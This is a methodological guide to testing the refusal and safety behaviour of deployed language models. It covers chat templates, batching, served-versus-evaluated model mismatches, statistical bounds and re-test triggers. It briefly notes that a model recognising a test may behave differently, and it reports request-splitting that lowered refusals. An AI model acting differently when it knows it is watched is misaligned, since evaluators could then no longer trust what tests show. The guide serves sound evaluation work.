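Some products, however, force a model to choose from a set of options. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tested 14 models on questions in which every option was harmful, and some models that refused the open-ended version of a request picked or defended a harmful option. A company whose product restricts answers this way should test refusals under the same restriction.

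Changing the format of a test often changes how it is scored too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. A program extracted the chosen letter from each multiple-choice response, while another model judged the open-ended answers, so the gap can't be attributed to the tested models' behaviour alone.

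The material around a request also matters, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a comparison in which 95% of judgements rated simulated audits less realistic than matching records of real use. The paper narrows this gap by running the tested model inside a real agent program, such as Claude Code, so that the system prompt, tool definitions and reminders match deployment.

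### Published tests and served models

Customers who rely on a developer's published safety tests need to know that the tests covered the model they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined the public documents of seven developers and six hosting companies. It looked for a fixed version of the evaluated model, a version identifier that customers can see when they use the model, and an account of which changes lead to new tests or limit how far the old results apply. None of the 13 providers met the full standard.

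The paper also reports four small probes of deployed systems. They covered:

- replies that steer a user away from harm without refusing
- differences between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3
- differences between languages within one deployment
- changes over 30 days under settings meant to make answers repeatable

The probes showed that behaviour can vary in all these respects, but not why. For example, a change over 30 days could come from new weights, an edited system prompt or a different filter. Four probes also cannot show how often such variation occurs across the industry.

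*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found much the same in a sample of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the developers published safety figures, and five documented a version that customers could pin. Only Anthropic named an evaluated version that customers could call, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the service was running it. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Both audits covered only public information, so providers may have better internal records.

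### A test plan

A company can establish that link for its own product by testing the system it deploys. It needs the same three sets of prompts used to check a fine-tuned model: harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious (to catch over-refusal), and ordinary tasks.

Refusals of harmless and harmful requests need separate figures, because a drop in refusals is an improvement only when the requests are harmless. When Gringras used software that split each request into parts, GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, and Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

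The baseline is the native template with the production system prompt, built with the developer's reference code. The team runs it twice to see how much the results vary by chance, then changes one thing at a time:

| Change from the baseline | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Remove the system message | Lost instructions |
| Use a minimal template | A wrong template or an exposed completion endpoint |
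| Leave out the generation prompt | A template option that the server drops |
| Reverse the reasoning setting | A different ending to the prompt |
| Supply the first words of the reply, if callers can | Text in the model's own turn |
| Add tools | A move from chat to agent work |
| Require a fixed answer format | Output that another program will read |
| Use production batches | Padding errors and small numerical differences |

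Finally, the team tests the complete production system, because two changes that are harmless separately may cause problems together. If the product summarises long conversations, the team also runs the compaction test.

Batching can affect refusals even when the padding is correct. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the batch size, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured this effect on small models. After correction, only about 0.16% of safety results changed with the batch. On 55 prompts chosen because their results had changed before, vLLM's standard mode produced 22 changes, and a mode designed to give the same output at any batch size produced none. The effect is far smaller than that of a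 missing template.

Each reply should get one of four labels: refusal, safe answer without refusal, harmful help, or incoherent text. The last label keeps empty replies and repetition loops from counting as harm or good behaviour. Since automatic judges disagree, a person should read every pair of replies whose label changed. When Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand, only 17 were real. Gringras found that scoring refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

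NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends comparing results from a small trial with the developer's published scores before the full run, and investigating any large gap. It lists a misconfigured chat template among the possible causes. The guidance is mainly for capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but a wrong template would affect both kinds of test.

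### What the numbers can show

Suppose that the model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. At that rate, a service receiving 10,000 such requests would answer about 100 of them. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts approximates this upper limit, provided that there were no failures and the number of prompts isn't very small.

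| Prompts with no failures | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row appears in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), which sent each prompt five times a day and warns that five identical answers don't prove that a service is stable.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and typical of the requests in question. Ten rewordings each of 30 requests provide less information than 300 different requests. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for prompts that cause failures. A test set chosen to provoke failures can't predict the failure rate in everyday use. OpenAI raises this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

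To compare two formats, the team should use the same prompts in both, so that a difference can't come from one format having had harder requests. Here is an invented result for 300 harmful requests:

| | Harmful answer in minimal template | No harmful answer in minimal template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer in native template | 4 | 2 |
| No harmful answer in native template | 14 | 280 |

The failure rate rose from 2% (6 requests) to 6% (18 requests). Only the 16 requests with different results help to show whether the format made a difference. If it made none, each of them would be equally likely to fail in either template. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, would be

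2 × (120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.0042

or about 0.4%. The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 14, 15 or all 16 of the requests could fail only in the minimal template. This calculation is the exact form of *McNemar's test*. The estimated rise is 4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.6, so the team has good evidence of a rise but only a rough idea of its size.

Testing eight changes at a 5% threshold each gives about a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by eight lowers it to about 0.6%, which the example still meets.

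The Gemini test shows why the direction of changes matters. In two runs through OpenRouter, the model complied with 57 of 100 requests each time, but the results for 36 requests changed. Since the total stayed the same, 18 changed in each direction, as expected from random variation. Between the two routes, the model complied with 51 requests only through OpenRouter and none only through Google. The counting method missed some of Google's harmful answers, so the real difference was probably less extreme.

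### When to test again

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for public disclosure or new tests: a change in capabilities or refusals, a measurable drift in behaviour, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or tokenizer. A company can use a similar scheme internally:

| Event | Minimum re-test |
|---|---|
| New weights, fine-tuning or stronger compression of the weights | The whole plan |
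| New template, tokenizer or default system message | Token comparison, then the whole plan |
| New operator instructions, tools or guard model | The complete production system with all three prompt sets |
| New serving software, hardware or batch settings | Token and padding checks, then the complete production system |
| New method or model for summarising conversations | The compaction test |
| Unexplained change in behaviour | The complete production system, then a search for the cause |

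*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh one. The fixed set makes versions comparable, and the fresh set catches failures that the team hasn't already tuned the system to avoid. The paper also suggests a simple measure of drift:

D = prompts whose outcome changed ÷ all prompts

In the invented example, D is 16 ÷ 300, or 5.3%. In the two OpenRouter runs it was 36%, even though the overall rate hadn't changed. So D is good for finding replies to inspect, but the paired comparison is better for deciding whether safety has worsened.

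Passing these tests doesn't show that the next version will be safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, with a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible answers can't guarantee it will stay aligned after an update.

### What to log

Most of what a team needs to investigate a format fault isn't user text. For each request, the server can record:

- the versions or hashes of the weights, template, tokenizer and system prompt
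- the version of the serving software and the reasoning setting
- the number of tokens and whether the software truncated or compacted anything
- the model name that an outside provider returned, if there is one
- a label for the reply, such as refusal or incoherent text

The model name returned in a response can reveal an unannounced change of model. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) found that DeepSeek had redirected its "deepseek-v4-flash" endpoint to a newer model on 19 September 2026. The name in the responses had changed, so the paper kept the later measurements separate. An unchanged name is only weak evidence that the model is the same, as the Gemini case shows.

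Hashing a user's message doesn't make it anonymous. Someone with the log could guess short messages, hash them, and look for matches, so hashing only the parts the company wrote is safer. If an incident requires the full conversation, the team can store that conversation separately with restricted access and a deletion date.

Refusal rates in live traffic are hard to interpret because users' requests change from week to week. Sending a fixed set of test prompts through the production system every day avoids this problem and collects no user data. The prompts need to take the same path as users' requests, including any filters and batching.

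### What an outside assessor can establish

An assessor with only API access can find out how a service answered particular prompts, through a particular route, at the time of the test. Repeating the prompts later can reveal changes, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) develops this approach for continuous monitoring. Sending the same prompts through two routes at the same time can show that the routes differ.

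Identifying the cause, or confirming that nothing has changed, is much harder. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the errors they make at the edge of their knowledge. It flagged none of nine hosts that served compressed versions of two models, so passing such a check doesn't prove that a host runs the original weights. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a system prompt added by a provider can also change the text enough to make a test falsely indicate that the host substituted another model.

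Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a dishonest provider can cut costs by secretly serving a cheaper model. The provider could also switch models during an audit. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can rule this out by itself, and proposes attaching a cryptographic proof to each response. A proof that covered only the weights would leave the template and system prompt unchecked, and a format mismatch can occur in either.

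The assessor can ask the provider for the token IDs of a few test conversations, which would expose many template faults, and for hashes of the template and system prompt, which would make later changes easier to detect. The hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, though customers still have to trust that it runs the version it names.

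Assessors may also lack permission to test a deployed system. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that either banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing. Until that exists, an assessor should get written permission to run the tests and publish the results.
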